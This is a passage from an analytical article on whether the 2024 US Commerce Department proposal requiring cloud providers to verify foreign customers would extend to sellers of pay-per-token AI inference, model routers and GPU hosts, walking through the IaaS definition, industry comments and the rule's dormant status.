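# Whether cloud know-your-customer rules cover customers who only buy AI inference

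## The 2024 proposal and the customers in question

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a seller to establish who a customer is before or while serving them. American banks have worked under such rules for decades. For cloud computing, the United States has only a proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published on 29 January 2024. It would require companies that rent out computing power to check the identity of their foreign customers and tell the government when one of them trains a large artificial intelligence (AI) model.

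The 2024 proposal concerns infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the rental of computing resources on which customers can run software of their choice. Many people now use AI without renting such resources. They pay for inference, the running of a trained model to produce output, and are charged by the amount of text. Whether identity checks designed for server rental extend to them depends on exactly what they buy and on the wording of the proposal, which Commerce has never made final.

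### What a pay-per-token customer buys

Language models read and write text in tokens, fragments that average somewhat less than an English word. Under pay-per-token access, the customer opens an account, receives a secret key and uses a program to send text to the seller's API (application programming interface, the address where software takes requests from other software). The seller's machines run the model on the text and return an answer. The bill is the number of tokens read times one price, plus the number written times another. If reading costs 50 cents per million tokens and writing costs $2 per million, a request with 3,000 tokens in and 1,000 tokens out costs 0.35 cents, and ten thousand such requests cost $35.

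An inference customer picks the model, writes the prompt and sets a few options, such as the maximum length of the answer. They cannot choose the operating system or install programs. They also do not get a machine of their own, even briefly, because the seller's software usually batches requests from many customers and runs them through the same chips at once. By contrast, someone who rents a server by the hour gets an empty computer and decides what to put on it.

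Several businesses may stand between the chips and the person who typed the question.

| Layer | What it sells | What it normally knows about its buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | Use of chips in a data center, often on a long lease | The cloud provider's corporate identity, credit and contract |
| Cloud provider | Servers, by the hour or by the year | The inference host's company name, how it pays, how many machines it runs and how busy they are |
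| Inference host | A model's answers, by the token | An email address, a payment method, IP addresses, and the text while the model processes it |
| Model router | One account and one key that reach many inference hosts | The same details as a host would have, plus which models and hosts the user calls |
| User | Nothing, or an app for other people | Whatever the app records about its own users |

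One company, such as a large cloud firm, may own the chips, rent out servers and sell tokens. When separate companies do these things, each knows little about anyone beyond its direct customers. If a model router forwards requests from thousands of people, the inference host sees one business customer, the router, and the cloud provider sees one tenant, the host. Requiring the cloud provider to identify its own customer would therefore reveal only the name of the inference host, which is usually already known.

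Even the seller closest to the user may know little about them. In 2021, Commerce asked cloud companies what they collected before opening an account. The Bureau of Industry and Security reports that there was no uniform practice, though most companies required an email address and a means of payment. Those companies sold access to servers, while a seller of inference typically makes far smaller sales and so has little commercial reason to ask for more.

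Open-weight models further increase the number of companies that can sell inference. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine its output for a given input. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access to the model. Others publish them, so anyone with suitable hardware can download them, load them into serving software and offer the model through an API. Many licenses allow this commercially. The developer does not need a contract with the inference host, sees none of the requests and may earn nothing from them. Several hosts can sell the same model, and a customer can switch between them by changing an address and a key in a settings file. A developer that regrets the release can take down its own copy, but copies on other people's machines will keep working. The developer of a closed model can cut off a customer wherever it controls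 access to the weights.

There are three reasons for wanting to identify inference buyers. A capable model can help an attacker find software flaws or write convincing fraudulent messages, and investigators would like to know who holds the account. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, requires many outputs, and a competitor can buy them through accounts that hide its identity. AI agents are programs that pursue a task by calling a model repeatedly, and if one host cuts off an agent built on an open-weight model, the agent can switch to another, so no single provider can stop it by withdrawing the model.

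Commerce gave different reasons in 2024. The preamble by the Bureau of Industry and Security describes foreign hackers who rent American servers, use them for theft and espionage, and move to new servers before investigators catch up. Its passage on AI is about large computing clusters and the foreign customers who might train models on them. Inference customers could also switch suppliers easily, but the drafters did not discuss that.

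### Whom providers would have to identify

The duties would fall on any US person that offers IaaS, even as a free trial. They would cover US companies that resell somebody else's servers, but not the foreign subsidiaries of US providers. The part of the IaaS definition that matters most for inference is that the customer can "deploy and run software that is not predefined". The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The low figure is a core group of cloud providers. The high figure adds all 1,812 US telecommunications resellers because any of them might resell IaaS, though Commerce itself thought it unlikely that they all do. The estimate has no separate line for companies that sell model output, which is some evidence that the drafters did not have them in mind, though a cost estimate does not narrow a legal definition.

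Each provider would have to write and follow a Customer Identification Program (CIP), a procedure fitted to its size, its products and the risks they carry. The name and the idea come from banking, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) compared the program to those that financial institutions have had for many years. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 required banks to check new customers' identities, and the resulting 2003 rules required each bank to form a reasonable belief that it knows the customer's true identity. Commerce copied that standard almost word for word, but its proposal requires less than the bank rules in two respects. Banks must collect an identification number, such as a taxpayer or passport number, while Commerce left out national identification numbers as unduly burdensome and unnecessary. Banks must also keep identity records for five years after an account closes, compared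 with two years under the 2024 proposal.

Banks check every customer, but the 2024 cloud proposal is aimed at foreign customers, so a provider would first have to find out which of its customers are foreign.

Under the proposed rule, a US person is a citizen, a lawful permanent resident, an entity organized under US law, or anyone located in the United States. A French student in Boston is therefore a US person, and so is an American in Lyon. The rule exempts accounts that belong wholly to US persons, but only after the provider has established that the customer and all the beneficial owners qualify. The customer's word is not enough, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's draft requires the provider to use reasonable due diligence to determine the true identity of anyone who claims to be a US person.

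It is less clear how much information an American would have to provide, because the preamble and the draft regulation do not quite match. Under the preamble, providers collect the full minimum set of data from all prospective customers but verify only the foreign ones. The draft regulation requires the full set from foreign customers and foreign owners, and lets each provider decide what it needs to tell the two groups apart. Another clause has the provider confirm US status through the same documentary or other checks that it applies to foreigners. On any of these readings, a provider would need some information about its American customers. Commerce seems to have seen the difficulty, since it asked commenters whether the data would let providers distinguish foreign customers accurately, and whether to require secure deletion of the data once an account proves to be wholly American.

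### The identity check, step by step

Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would have to obtain at least:

- the full legal name, or for a business every name under which it trades;
- a street address and the places from which the customer will use the product, with the country of organization and the names of the beneficial owners if the customer is a company;
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number, an account number or a cryptocurrency wallet address;
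- an email address and a telephone number;
- the IP addresses from which the customer reaches or administers the account, with the date and time of each access.

The last item amounts to a running log, so it cannot be complete on the day an account opens. The Bureau of Industry and Security ties it to continuing verification of who controls the account. The log might hold a few administrative sessions a week for a rented server, but an API customer may send the seller thousands of requests an hour.

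Corporate customers would also have to name their beneficial owners, the individuals who either exercise substantial control over the company or own at least 25 percent of it. Treasury had already applied the same ownership threshold to banks' corporate customers. The provider would identify each beneficial owner as if that person were opening the account, and would require the customer to report new ones. At most four people can qualify through ownership. If a company has five equal shareholders, none of them does, so its beneficial owners could be identified only by the control test. Commerce asked for comments on what "substantial control" should mean.

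The provider would then verify the information it has collected, using documents, other methods or both. The draft does not require a particular document or database. If an ordinary check on a company fails or leaves doubts, the provider would have to investigate the individuals behind the account, including its signatories.

For customers who fail verification, each CIP would have to set out when the provider refuses an account, on what terms a customer may use one while checks continue, when the provider closes it, and how a legitimate customer can contest a mistake. The draft is unsettled on timing. It requires verification before an account is opened, but then allows restricted or closely monitored use while verification continues, and the preamble raises the question of whether providers should give anyone access before a successful check. The answer matters a good deal for a product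 that a customer can put to full use within an hour of signing up.

Providers would have to keep records of the identifying data, the documents and the checks for at least two years after an account is closed or last used. Commerce chose this period so that law enforcement could obtain the data if an account later came under suspicion. Providers would have to protect the records, for example by encryption, and restrict access to employees who need to see them. They could still share threat information with other providers.

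Providers would keep the customer files and send Commerce an annual certification describing how the program works, how the company detects malicious activity and how many foreign customers' accounts remain unverified. For each unverified account, the provider would give the date it supplied the service, its plan for checking the customer and the date it will cut the account off if the check fails. Commerce could demand a copy of any CIP within ten days, inspect companies it judged risky and request audits. A new provider would have to certify its program before serving its first foreign customer. Existing providers could expect about a year to comply after publication of a final rule.

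The rule would not apply directly to foreign resellers, meaning foreign persons who open an IaaS account in order to supply IaaS to others. The Bureau of Industry and Security would instead regulate them through their American suppliers. A US provider could deal only with foreign resellers that run a CIP to the same standard, and would have to certify their programs to Commerce along with its own. If there were evidence that a reseller had no working program or was making no good-faith effort to prevent abuse, the provider would have to take steps to close the account, and to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem. US resellers would count as providers themselves, though they could adopt the CIP of the company whose servers they resell. Providers would also have to file a report when a foreign person's transaction could result in the training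 of a large AI model of concern.

### Special measures, exemptions and penalties

Besides routine identification, the 2024 proposal includes special measures that would let the Secretary of Commerce prohibit or set conditions on accounts for particular foreigners. One measure would apply to a whole country if a significant number of people there offer US IaaS that others use for malicious cyber activity, or obtain it for that purpose themselves. The other would apply to a named foreign person with a pattern of such conduct. These measures are also modelled on financial rules. Since 2001 the Treasury has been able to impose special measures on foreign banks and countries that it finds to be of "primary money laundering concern", and the proposal uses the similar phrase "primary malicious cyber-enabled activity concern".

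Before acting, the Secretary would consult the State, Treasury, Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments and the Director of National Intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists the factors the Secretary must weigh. For a country, they are the extent to which it is a source of attacks and whether it has a legal assistance treaty with the United States. For a person, they are the extent to which customers use that person's services for legitimate business and whether milder steps would be enough. In choosing a measure, the Secretary must also consider competitive harm to US providers.

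The preamble and the draft regulation give different timetables. According to the preamble, a determination takes effect 30 days after publication. Under the draft regulation, the measure takes effect immediately, but providers need not act on it for 180 days. A measure can last at most 365 days unless the Secretary publishes an extension. If the draft regulation governs, a measure without an extension would therefore bind providers for about half a year.

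A provider could also seek an exemption from most of the CIP duties by setting up an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program and asking the Secretary to find that the provider follows security best practices. Under the program, the provider would define "red flags", patterns that suggest malicious use, then watch for them and respond by contacting the customer, restricting payment methods, closing the account or calling the police. Senior management or the board would have to approve the program. Much of this follows the identity-theft rules that US regulators wrote for banks and other creditors in 2007. Commerce would also give a provider credit for cooperating with law enforcement and for joining a consortium that shares data on abuse in privacy-preserving form. An exempt provider would therefore monitor what customers do instead of checking who they are. The exemption would not cover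 the training report, and the Secretary could revoke it at any time.

Violations would be punishable under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the 1977 statute behind most US sanctions. The maximum civil penalty per violation is the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. Willful violations carry a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. If the rule did cover inference, the maximum civil penalty for a violation involving a $35 account would always be the fixed amount, because twice the transaction's value would be far smaller.

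### From the 2021 order to a dormant proposal

The idea predates the current concern with AI. President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. In a letter to Congress quoted by LexBlog, he complained that foreign actors rent infrastructure, then destroy the evidence and leave before officials can obtain information through legal process. The order directed Commerce to propose identity checks for foreign IaaS customers and gave it the power to use the special measures. The Biden administration at first took no position on the order. On 24 September 2021, the Department of Commerce published *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), an advance notice asking for views before it drafted a rule.

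Twenty-one comments came in. Many commenters supported record-keeping by a broad range of providers, but some doubted the rule would work, since a skilled attacker can get past an identity check. Most expected it to burden providers. Commenters also disagreed about whether it should cover companies that sell software or development platforms but not servers, a business similar to that of inference hosts today.

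President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 brought AI into the rulemaking. It told Commerce to add the training report and to make US providers responsible for identity checks by their foreign resellers. Three months later, Commerce issued one draft rule to implement both orders. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its announcement that the draft incorporated many of the 2021 comments. The comment period closed on 29 April 2024 (Akin Gump, *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, 2024). The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, was among the critics. Its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) accepted the goal of keeping foreign attackers off American clouds but argued that flaws in the proposed solutions would make them ineffective.

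Commerce had not issued a final rule when President Trump returned to office and revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. He left in place Order 13984, which he had issued in 2021, so the proposal lost only part of its legal basis. Order 13984 still supports the identity checks on a US provider's own foreign customers, the records, the exemptions and the special measures. The training report and the explicit duty to police foreign resellers came from Order 14110. Commerce might still defend some reseller duties, because Order 13984, as the Bureau of Industry and Security describes it, calls for procedures to verify foreign sub-lessees as well as lessees. The order offers no comparable support for the training report. Order 13984 itself depends on the 1977 statute and on the national emergency over malicious cyber activity that President Obama declared in 2015, which lapses unless the President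 renews it each year.

No public source makes clear where the proposal stands now. The obvious place to look is the Unified Agenda, the government's periodic list of rules in preparation. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Trump's 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026), the White House released the current edition in early July 2026, apparently as the only one for the year. The Agenda lists rules as active, completed, or long-term, meaning that the agency expects no action within twelve months. The Department of Commerce's *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations* (2026) covers the department's planned actions from November 2025 through October 2026.

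*Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a summary of Commerce's entries by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, does not list the cloud identity rule under any heading, including short-term, long-term, completed and withdrawn. The firm's account of the Spring 2025 edition, *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*, omits it too. Both summaries are selections of rules that affect international trade, so the omissions prove nothing by themselves. They are still some evidence, because both lists include other rules on information and communications technology, the field of the Commerce office that would receive reports of violations under the 2024 proposal. The 2025 list also includes a planned rule on cloud and data center services that is easy to confuse with this one, but it concerns suppliers controlled by foreign adversaries rather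 than foreign customers of American suppliers, the subject of the 2024 proposal.

Two policy databases still list the 2024 proposal as open. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists it as proposed and not yet enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* gives its status since 29 April 2024 as "processing consultation". These entries change only when an editor updates them, so they are better evidence that nobody has noticed a final rule or a withdrawal than that anyone at Commerce is working on either. Together with the agenda, they suggest that the proposal is formally pending but inactive.

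Commerce does not appear to have replaced the 2024 proposal either. The remote-access rule, an interim final export-control rule in force since 19 November 2026, also concerns remote access to computing power, but it is a separate rulemaking (its identifier is 0694-AK50, and the 2024 proposal's is 0694-AJ35). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule's core as a license requirement for advanced chips in data centers that supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the purpose as stopping companies from getting around chip restrictions through data centers in third countries.

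The 2024 proposal is not final, so it does not currently require any cloud provider, inference host or model router to verify customers' identities. Commerce could still finalize the parts that rest on Order 13984 without starting again. It would be relying on comments from a period that closed in April 2024, and US courts expect a final rule to be a logical outgrowth of what the agency proposed. A version that expressly named sellers of inference would probably need a new notice and round of comments.

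## Whether pay-per-token access counts as infrastructure as a service

Commerce could cover inference without new wording if its proposed definition of IaaS were broad enough. The definition comes from Executive Order 13984, so the revocation of the 2023 AI order did not remove it. The President's notice in the Federal Register (2026) continuing the cyber emergency still lists Order 13984 among the steps taken to address that emergency.

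### The definition and where its wording comes from

The 2024 proposal defines an IaaS product by two conditions joined by "and", so a product must meet both. It must provide "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources" (the resources condition), and the customer must be able to use it to "deploy and run software that is not predefined" (the software condition).

The rest of the definition says that the customer usually does not control most of the hardware but does control the operating systems, the storage and any applications. It covers free trials. It also covers both managed products, where the provider handles some of the configuration or maintenance, and unmanaged ones, where the provider only keeps the product available. The customer may have a virtual server on a shared machine or a whole machine to itself. Whether inference counts depends on the words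 "software" and "predefined", which Commerce did not define in the draft regulation, as AGORA reproduces it, although it defined terms as general as "predictability" and "manageability".

The wording closely follows *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), published by the same department's technical standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). That document sorts cloud services into three models. With infrastructure as a service, the customer obtains processing, storage, networks and other fundamental resources and can run "arbitrary software", which may include operating systems. With platform as a service (PaaS), the customer supplies an application and the provider manages everything beneath it. For example, a developer might upload the code for a web shop without ever seeing the server that runs it. With software as a service (SaaS),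 the customer uses the provider's application, such as web-based email, and controls at most a few settings.

Pay-per-token access fits the SaaS description well. Mell and Grance allow for customers who reach the application through a program interface instead of a browser, and an option such as maximum answer length is the kind of limited setting they had in mind. However, most API customers are developers, and *Evaluation of Cloud Computing Services Based on NIST SP 800-145* (Simmon, 2018), a NIST guide to applying the definition, separates PaaS from SaaS partly by whether the main customers are developers or end users. But a PaaS customer deploys an application on the provider's system, while a token buyer's application runs somewhere else and only sends requests. Even if having developers as customers made inference a platform, it would not be infrastructure in NIST's scheme.

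NIST distinguishes IaaS, a service customers buy, from cloud infrastructure, the hardware and software underneath every cloud service. Simmon's guide therefore also answers the common argument that AI inference must be infrastructure because it uses so many chips. Webmail runs on servers too, but its users don't rent them. A prompt is also very different from "arbitrary software", which the guide explains as many types of software for a virtual machine or a desktop computer.

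The NIST categories are only background, however. Mell and Grance wrote them for broad comparisons between services, and Simmon concedes that sorting a particular service often involves some subjective judgment. Order 13984 also replaced NIST's word "arbitrary" with "not predefined", which seems to set a lower bar. Software is arbitrary if the customer can run more or less anything, but it is "not predefined" if the customer rather than the provider decides what it is. A developer who uploads a web shop to a platform meets that test, so the proposal, read literally, would cover some of what NIST calls PaaS.

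Whether the definition covers many platforms then depends largely on the word "typically". In the proposed text, the word qualifies the statement that customers leave most of the hardware to the provider, and the same sentence adds that customers control the operating systems and applications. If "typically" applies to the whole sentence, control over the operating system is common but not required, and the definition covers these platforms. If it applies only to the hardware, that control is required, and they are excluded. The grammar allows both readings, though a sentence describing the usual customer is an odd place for a legal requirement.

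BSA (2024), a trade association for software companies, argued that the definition of infrastructure as a service excludes both SaaS and PaaS, because customers of either use a platform or program that the provider has defined. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, storage, platform and computing services could all qualify if the customer can run software on them that is not predefined. The law firm's reading is closer to the definition's wording. BSA's reading holds for SaaS, but for PaaS it treats the platform as the relevant software and overlooks the application that the customer runs on it.

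### The narrow reading

Pay-per-token access probably meets the resources condition, because the seller's chips process the customer's text and the bill rises with the amount of text. One could object that "fundamental" resources are raw capacity that customers can put to any use, whereas a model's answer is a finished product. Commerce's treatment of domain names gives this objection some support. Its Bureau of Industry and Security excludes domain registration, the service of reserving a web address, because the registrar provides no processing, storage or other fundamental resource. Recording a name must take some processing, so incidental computing evidently does not count. But computing is much of what an inference customer pays for, so the resources condition is a weak basis for excluding inference.

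The software condition is much stronger. Token buyers cannot install programs, so they can only choose among models that the host has already set up. However long the list is, the host has defined each model in advance. Nothing belonging to the customer keeps running after the answer comes back.

Customers write software that uses the API, but they run it on their own laptops or on servers they rent elsewhere. If a customer rents a server to run it, the company that rents out the server is the IaaS provider and would have to identify the customer. The inference host only receives the software's requests.

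Other parts of the proposal support the same reading. At the start of the preamble, Commerce describes IaaS as a way to run software and store data "on servers offered for rent or lease". Commerce could also have used the draft's AI definitions to regulate model use. The draft defines an AI model by its ability to produce outputs from inputs, and its definition of a powerful "dual-use" model includes models that reach end users with safeguards attached. But its only AI-specific duty concerns training. This evidence is modest, because the AI definitions come from the 2023 order and the IaaS definition dates from January 2021, when few people bought model output by the token.

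### The broad reading

The best argument for covering inference comes from the preamble, where Commerce calls the definition "expansive" and says it wants to cover a broad range of products that foreign attackers can use. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the definition includes all services in which customers contract with a third party for access to hardware they do not manage, which, taken literally, describes inference exactly.

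Commerce then names three services that the definition would capture. Content delivery networks keep copies of a website's files on servers close to its visitors. Proxy services relay traffic so the destination sees the proxy's address instead of the user's. Domain name resolution turns a name such as example.com into the numerical address of a server. Commerce covers all three in one sentence of the preamble and does not explain how their customers deploy or run software. Some content delivery networks let customers run their own code, but Commerce did not limit its sentence to those. If looking up an address counts as IaaS, it seems strange to leave out an AI inference service that can use thousands of dollars' worth of chip time for one customer and write working attack code.

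The language on managed products and trials slightly strengthens the case for coverage. A managed product is still IaaS even though the provider does part of the administration, so an inference host would not fall outside the definition merely because it looks after the machines. Free trials also count, so having small accounts would not exempt it either.

The remaining condition concerns software, and the broad reading depends on treating a prompt as software. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for hosting companies, data centers and domain registrars, cites a NIST glossary that defines software as computer programs and associated data that may change during execution. Many developers send a long system prompt, a set of standing instructions, with every request. The developer, not the host, writes this prompt, and it may set out steps, conditions and exceptions much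 as a program does. A user can also paste a program into a prompt and ask the model to work through it line by line. An agent's prompt may describe a whole procedure, including which tools to call and when to stop. On this view, the model is a general-purpose machine that can be programmed in English.

### Which reading the text supports

Treating prompts as programs is a poor way to read this definition, though it is a reasonable way to think about language models. A host's serving program takes in a prompt as data, just as a search engine takes in a query or an online spreadsheet takes in a formula. If a prompt counted as software that the customer deploys, so would a search query, and search engines would have to check their foreign users' identities. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition made a similar point about websites that accept résumés or comments. Nearly every interactive service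 accepts text that the seller did not write, so on this reading the words "not predefined" would exclude almost nothing.

An agent program is software in the ordinary sense, but it usually runs on the customer's side, so the host receives only requests. The answer changes if the host also runs the agent program, because the customer has then deployed software on the host's machines.

The managed-product language makes clear that IaaS can be managed, but not that everything a provider manages is IaaS. Under the draft, the provider of a managed product is responsible for "some aspects" of configuration or maintenance, whereas an inference host is responsible for all of them.

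The three named services are harder to explain away. Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order* reads the software condition as excluding SaaS companies whose products perform predefined tasks, but notes that proxies and domain name resolution also perform predefined tasks. Either Commerce misapplied its own definition, or it reads the software condition loosely enough that inference might also meet it. Slack, Duffy and colleagues also stress the "expansive" definition and the three examples in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*. They advise companies with IaaS offerings to study the proposal closely, which is sensible for a company deciding how much legal risk to take.

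Legally, though, a preamble can explain a regulation but cannot add to it. Since the Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *Kisor v. Wilkie*, federal courts defer to an agency's reading of its own rule only if the rule is still genuinely ambiguous after they have tried the usual methods of interpretation. To cover inference, Commerce would have to persuade a court first that the three examples fit the text, and then that they extend to inference. Its discussion of the definition does not mention inference, prompts, or APIs. The proposal also carries criminal penalties, and courts are reluctant to read unclear wording broadly when people could go to prison.

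A broad reading would also raise a problem under the underlying statute. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) point out that Congress barred the President from using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to regulate information and informational materials, "regardless of format or medium of transmission". CCIA, whose members include large cloud providers, argued that counting content delivery, proxies and domain name resolution as infrastructure as a service would violate that limit. The argument would apply to a service that only produces text, but perhaps less strongly than it seems, because Treasury's sanctions regulations exempt only material that already exists when the transaction takes place, and a model generates its answer afterwards. An identity check is also a lighter restriction than a ban. Still, a court could avoid the question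 by reading the definition narrowly.

The text supports the narrow reading much better. A seller that offers only pay-per-token access to models it has chosen would probably fall outside the proposed rule, and the main reason for doubt is one careless sentence in the preamble. Commerce asked for comments on which categories of products belong in the definition, so it could remove the doubt in a final rule. Adding inference would be harder than excluding it, because the definition comes from Order 13984 and Commerce can't go beyond the order, though the President could amend it.

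### The objection that the definition has no clear limits

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition made the most detailed criticism of the definition, arguing that it "Lacks a Coherent and Rational Scope", partly because it doesn't define "software" or "predefined". To show how broadly the definition could be read, the Coalition cited earlier comments from the Motion Picture Association, which had argued that web hosting and domain registration count as IaaS and had extended the idea to online advertising and payment processing. The Coalition replied that if web hosting counts, anyone who wants to start a blog would have to go through an identity check.

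It also argued that the preamble conflicted with the rule's text. The customer of a content delivery network decides which files the network copies, but does not run them. If some of the files are applications, visitors to the customer's website run them. A virtual private network, which encrypts a user's traffic and passes it on, might be a "proxy service" in Commerce's sense, yet its users can do little more than choose a server location. The Coalition found the distinction between registering and resolving a domain name equally arbitrary, since the two services work together and companies often sell them together.

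The Coalition also drew an argument from the cost estimate. Commerce based its high figure on telecommunications resellers, but the Coalition thought a census category that covers computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting matched the definition much better. That category has more than 17,000 entities, nearly 700 times Commerce's low estimate.

The Coalition's members would have to comply with the rule, and it wanted Commerce to withdraw the proposal, so it had reason to make the definition look as wide as possible. Its comments are not entirely consistent. In some passages it argues that the definition could cover virtually any online service that accepts input from users. In others it is confident that virtual private networks and content delivery networks fall outside the text because their customers cannot run their own software. The second position is more careful and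 is essentially the narrow reading. The objection is therefore stronger against the preamble than against the definition, which is fairly clear for most products if one takes the software condition seriously.

Other groups also wanted the wording changed. SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, complained that the definitions were too broad. The Blockchain Association (2024) asked Commerce to confirm that participants who validate transactions or perform similar tasks on a blockchain are not IaaS providers. BSA wanted an express exclusion for PaaS and SaaS, though it believed the text already excluded them. Its proposed wording would exclude services that let users "connect to and use cloud-based applications over the internet", so ordinary pay-per-token access would almost certainly fall outside the rule.

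### Where coverage would begin

Most AI companies sell more than one product. The same host may offer a shared model by the token, let customers modify it, and rent out the underlying chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). The table shows how the software condition applies to seven common products, ordered roughly by how much the customer controls. All seven arguably meet the resources condition.

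| Product | What the customer supplies | Can the customer run its own software on it? | Result under the proposed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared pay-per-token endpoint | Prompts and a few settings | No: the host installed the model and the program that runs it | Outside |
| The same endpoint with the customer's own adapter | A small file of extra weights that adjusts a standard model | Probably not: the host's program reads the file as data | Probably outside |
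| Fine-tuning API | Examples of the desired answers | Probably not: the host's own program adjusts the model | Probably outside |
| Dedicated endpoint for uploaded weights | A complete model, which runs on chips reserved for the customer | It depends on whether the upload can contain code | Uncertain |
| Custom container on serverless GPUs | A package of the customer's own programs and the files they need | Yes | Inside, though BSA disagrees; clear coverage begins here |
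| Inference with a code-execution sandbox | Prompts, and often files or code | Probably, if the customer can determine what code runs | Uncertain, but closer to inside |
| Rented GPU server | Everything from the operating system up | Yes | Inside |

Adapters and uploaded models raise the question of whether weights are software. The proposal defines a model weight as a numerical parameter, and a file of numbers does nothing until a program reads it, much like a photograph uploaded to a printing service. But the NIST glossary counts associated data as part of software, and different weights can make the same serving program behave in completely different ways. The case for treating weights as software is stronger for a complete model than for an adapter, because a customer who uploads a complete model replaces nearly everything that determines the output. The customer could, for instance,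 upload a model stripped of its safeguards, which the host might never have examined.

File formats could decide some of these cases. Some formats for storing weights hold only numbers, while others can include instructions that the host's computer executes as it loads the file. Some published models also come with their own program files. A host that accepts only numbers has a good argument that its customers run only the host's software, while one that executes whatever code comes with the model is much closer to renting out a computer. Reserving the chips for one customer makes no difference. The definition mentions "dedicated" products, but the word describes how a provider allocates a machine, and the software condition still applies.

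The argument for excluding a fine-tuning API from infrastructure as a service is stronger than the argument for excluding a dedicated endpoint, because the customer supplies only examples and the host's program does the rest. Whether fine-tuning counts as training under the proposal is a separate question.

With a custom container, the customer packages its own programs and the provider runs them. "Serverless" means that the provider starts a machine when a request arrives and stops it afterwards, so the customer never manages one. A customer who uses a custom container on a serverless product has still deployed and run an application that the provider did not define, which is what the proposed text describes. BSA would exclude serverless products, presumably because the provider controls the underlying system, but that would be right only if the definition required the customer to control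 the operating system.

The sandbox is the most awkward case because it looks like an ordinary inference product. The customer asks a question, the model writes a short program to answer it, and the host runs the program on an isolated machine and returns the result. But customers can often also upload a script, or paste one into the prompt, and ask the model to run it. The definition depends on what the customer "is able to" do, so it would not matter that most people use the sandbox to draw charts. Code supplied this way is not predefined, although a host could point out that the model may refuse or alter it, that the machine disappears when the session ends, and that only certain programming languages work. Those limits only make the sandbox less useful as a server. If the sandbox also has internet access, it begins to resemble the disposable servers that worried Commerce.

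The proposed duties apply to an account "established to provide IaaS products", so the way a host sells the sandbox could matter in practice, especially if it has many small customers. If the host sold the sandbox as a separate product, it could try to limit identity checks to the customers who turn it on. If every account included the sandbox by default, someone who only wanted a document translated might have to supply a street address and a telephone number. Hosts could respond by removing the sandbox from ordinary accounts.

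### What sellers of identity checks claim

Some companies that sell identity verification take a much broader view. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* lists platforms that sell language models through an API as covered if foreign customers use "substantial compute". It lists managed AI services as covered, model routers as potentially covered, and GPU rental as "squarely covered".

VOVE ID correctly describes what the proposal would do about GPU rental, but its claim about APIs does not follow from the definition. It paraphrases the software condition accurately but never applies it to the products on its list, and the test it uses instead does not appear in the text. The definition has no threshold for computing power, and whether a customer is foreign affects whom an IaaS provider must verify, not whether the product is IaaS. VOVE ID includes managed services because they hide the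 computing layer from the customer, but this counts against including them, since the more a provider hides, the less likely it is that customers can run their own software. Routers might count as resellers, but only if what they pass on is IaaS.

VOVE ID has an interest in the answer because it sells document checks and sanctions screening, and its article recommends its products and ends by inviting readers to contact its sales team. The trade associations have the opposite interest. BSA's members sell the platforms and software that BSA wanted Commerce to exclude. BSA argued that attackers gain little from predefined software. That argument was easier to defend in April 2024 than it is now that models can find security flaws. These interests don't settle who is right, but the text does not support VOVE ID's reading.

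The VOVE ID article is also unreliable on the law. It describes identity checks and training reports as "statutory mandates from the underlying executive orders" and therefore not negotiable. An executive order is not a statute, and a President can revoke one, as happened with the order behind the training reports. The White House (2025) recorded the revocation in a notice on the same cyber emergency, more than a year before the date VOVE ID gives for its information. The article does acknowledge that the rule was not final as of May 2026.

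## Which businesses between the data center and the user would have to check identity

The servers that produce tokens are often IaaS, even if the tokens themselves are not. An inference host that rents GPU servers is a customer of a cloud provider, and the 2024 proposal would require the provider to identify the host. The proposal's definitions of customers and resellers determine whether anyone would also have to identify the host's users.

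### How the duty passes from one company to the next

The duty to check identity depends on who contracts with whom. In AGORA's copy of the draft regulation, a customer is someone who contracts with an IaaS provider to create or maintain an IaaS account, and an account is a formal business relationship "established to provide IaaS products". Someone who buys tokens from a host has no contract with the host's cloud provider, so the provider would not have to identify that person, even though their text passes through its servers. Buying tokens also does not make the person a beneficial owner of the host.

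The draft extends beyond direct customers only through resellers. It defines a reseller as someone who holds an IaaS account in order to offer the IaaS products, "in whole or in part", to a third party, and it defines a foreign reseller similarly.

A company meets either definition only if it provides infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to its own customers. A host that rents servers and sells only tokens meets neither, because it uses the servers to make a different product.

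### The argument from "in part"

The best argument for making the host identify its users rests on the words "in whole or in part." A host that rents a GPU server gets processing, storage, network capacity and the freedom to install software. It keeps that freedom for itself and sells the processing to its customers, so it arguably offers them part of an IaaS product.

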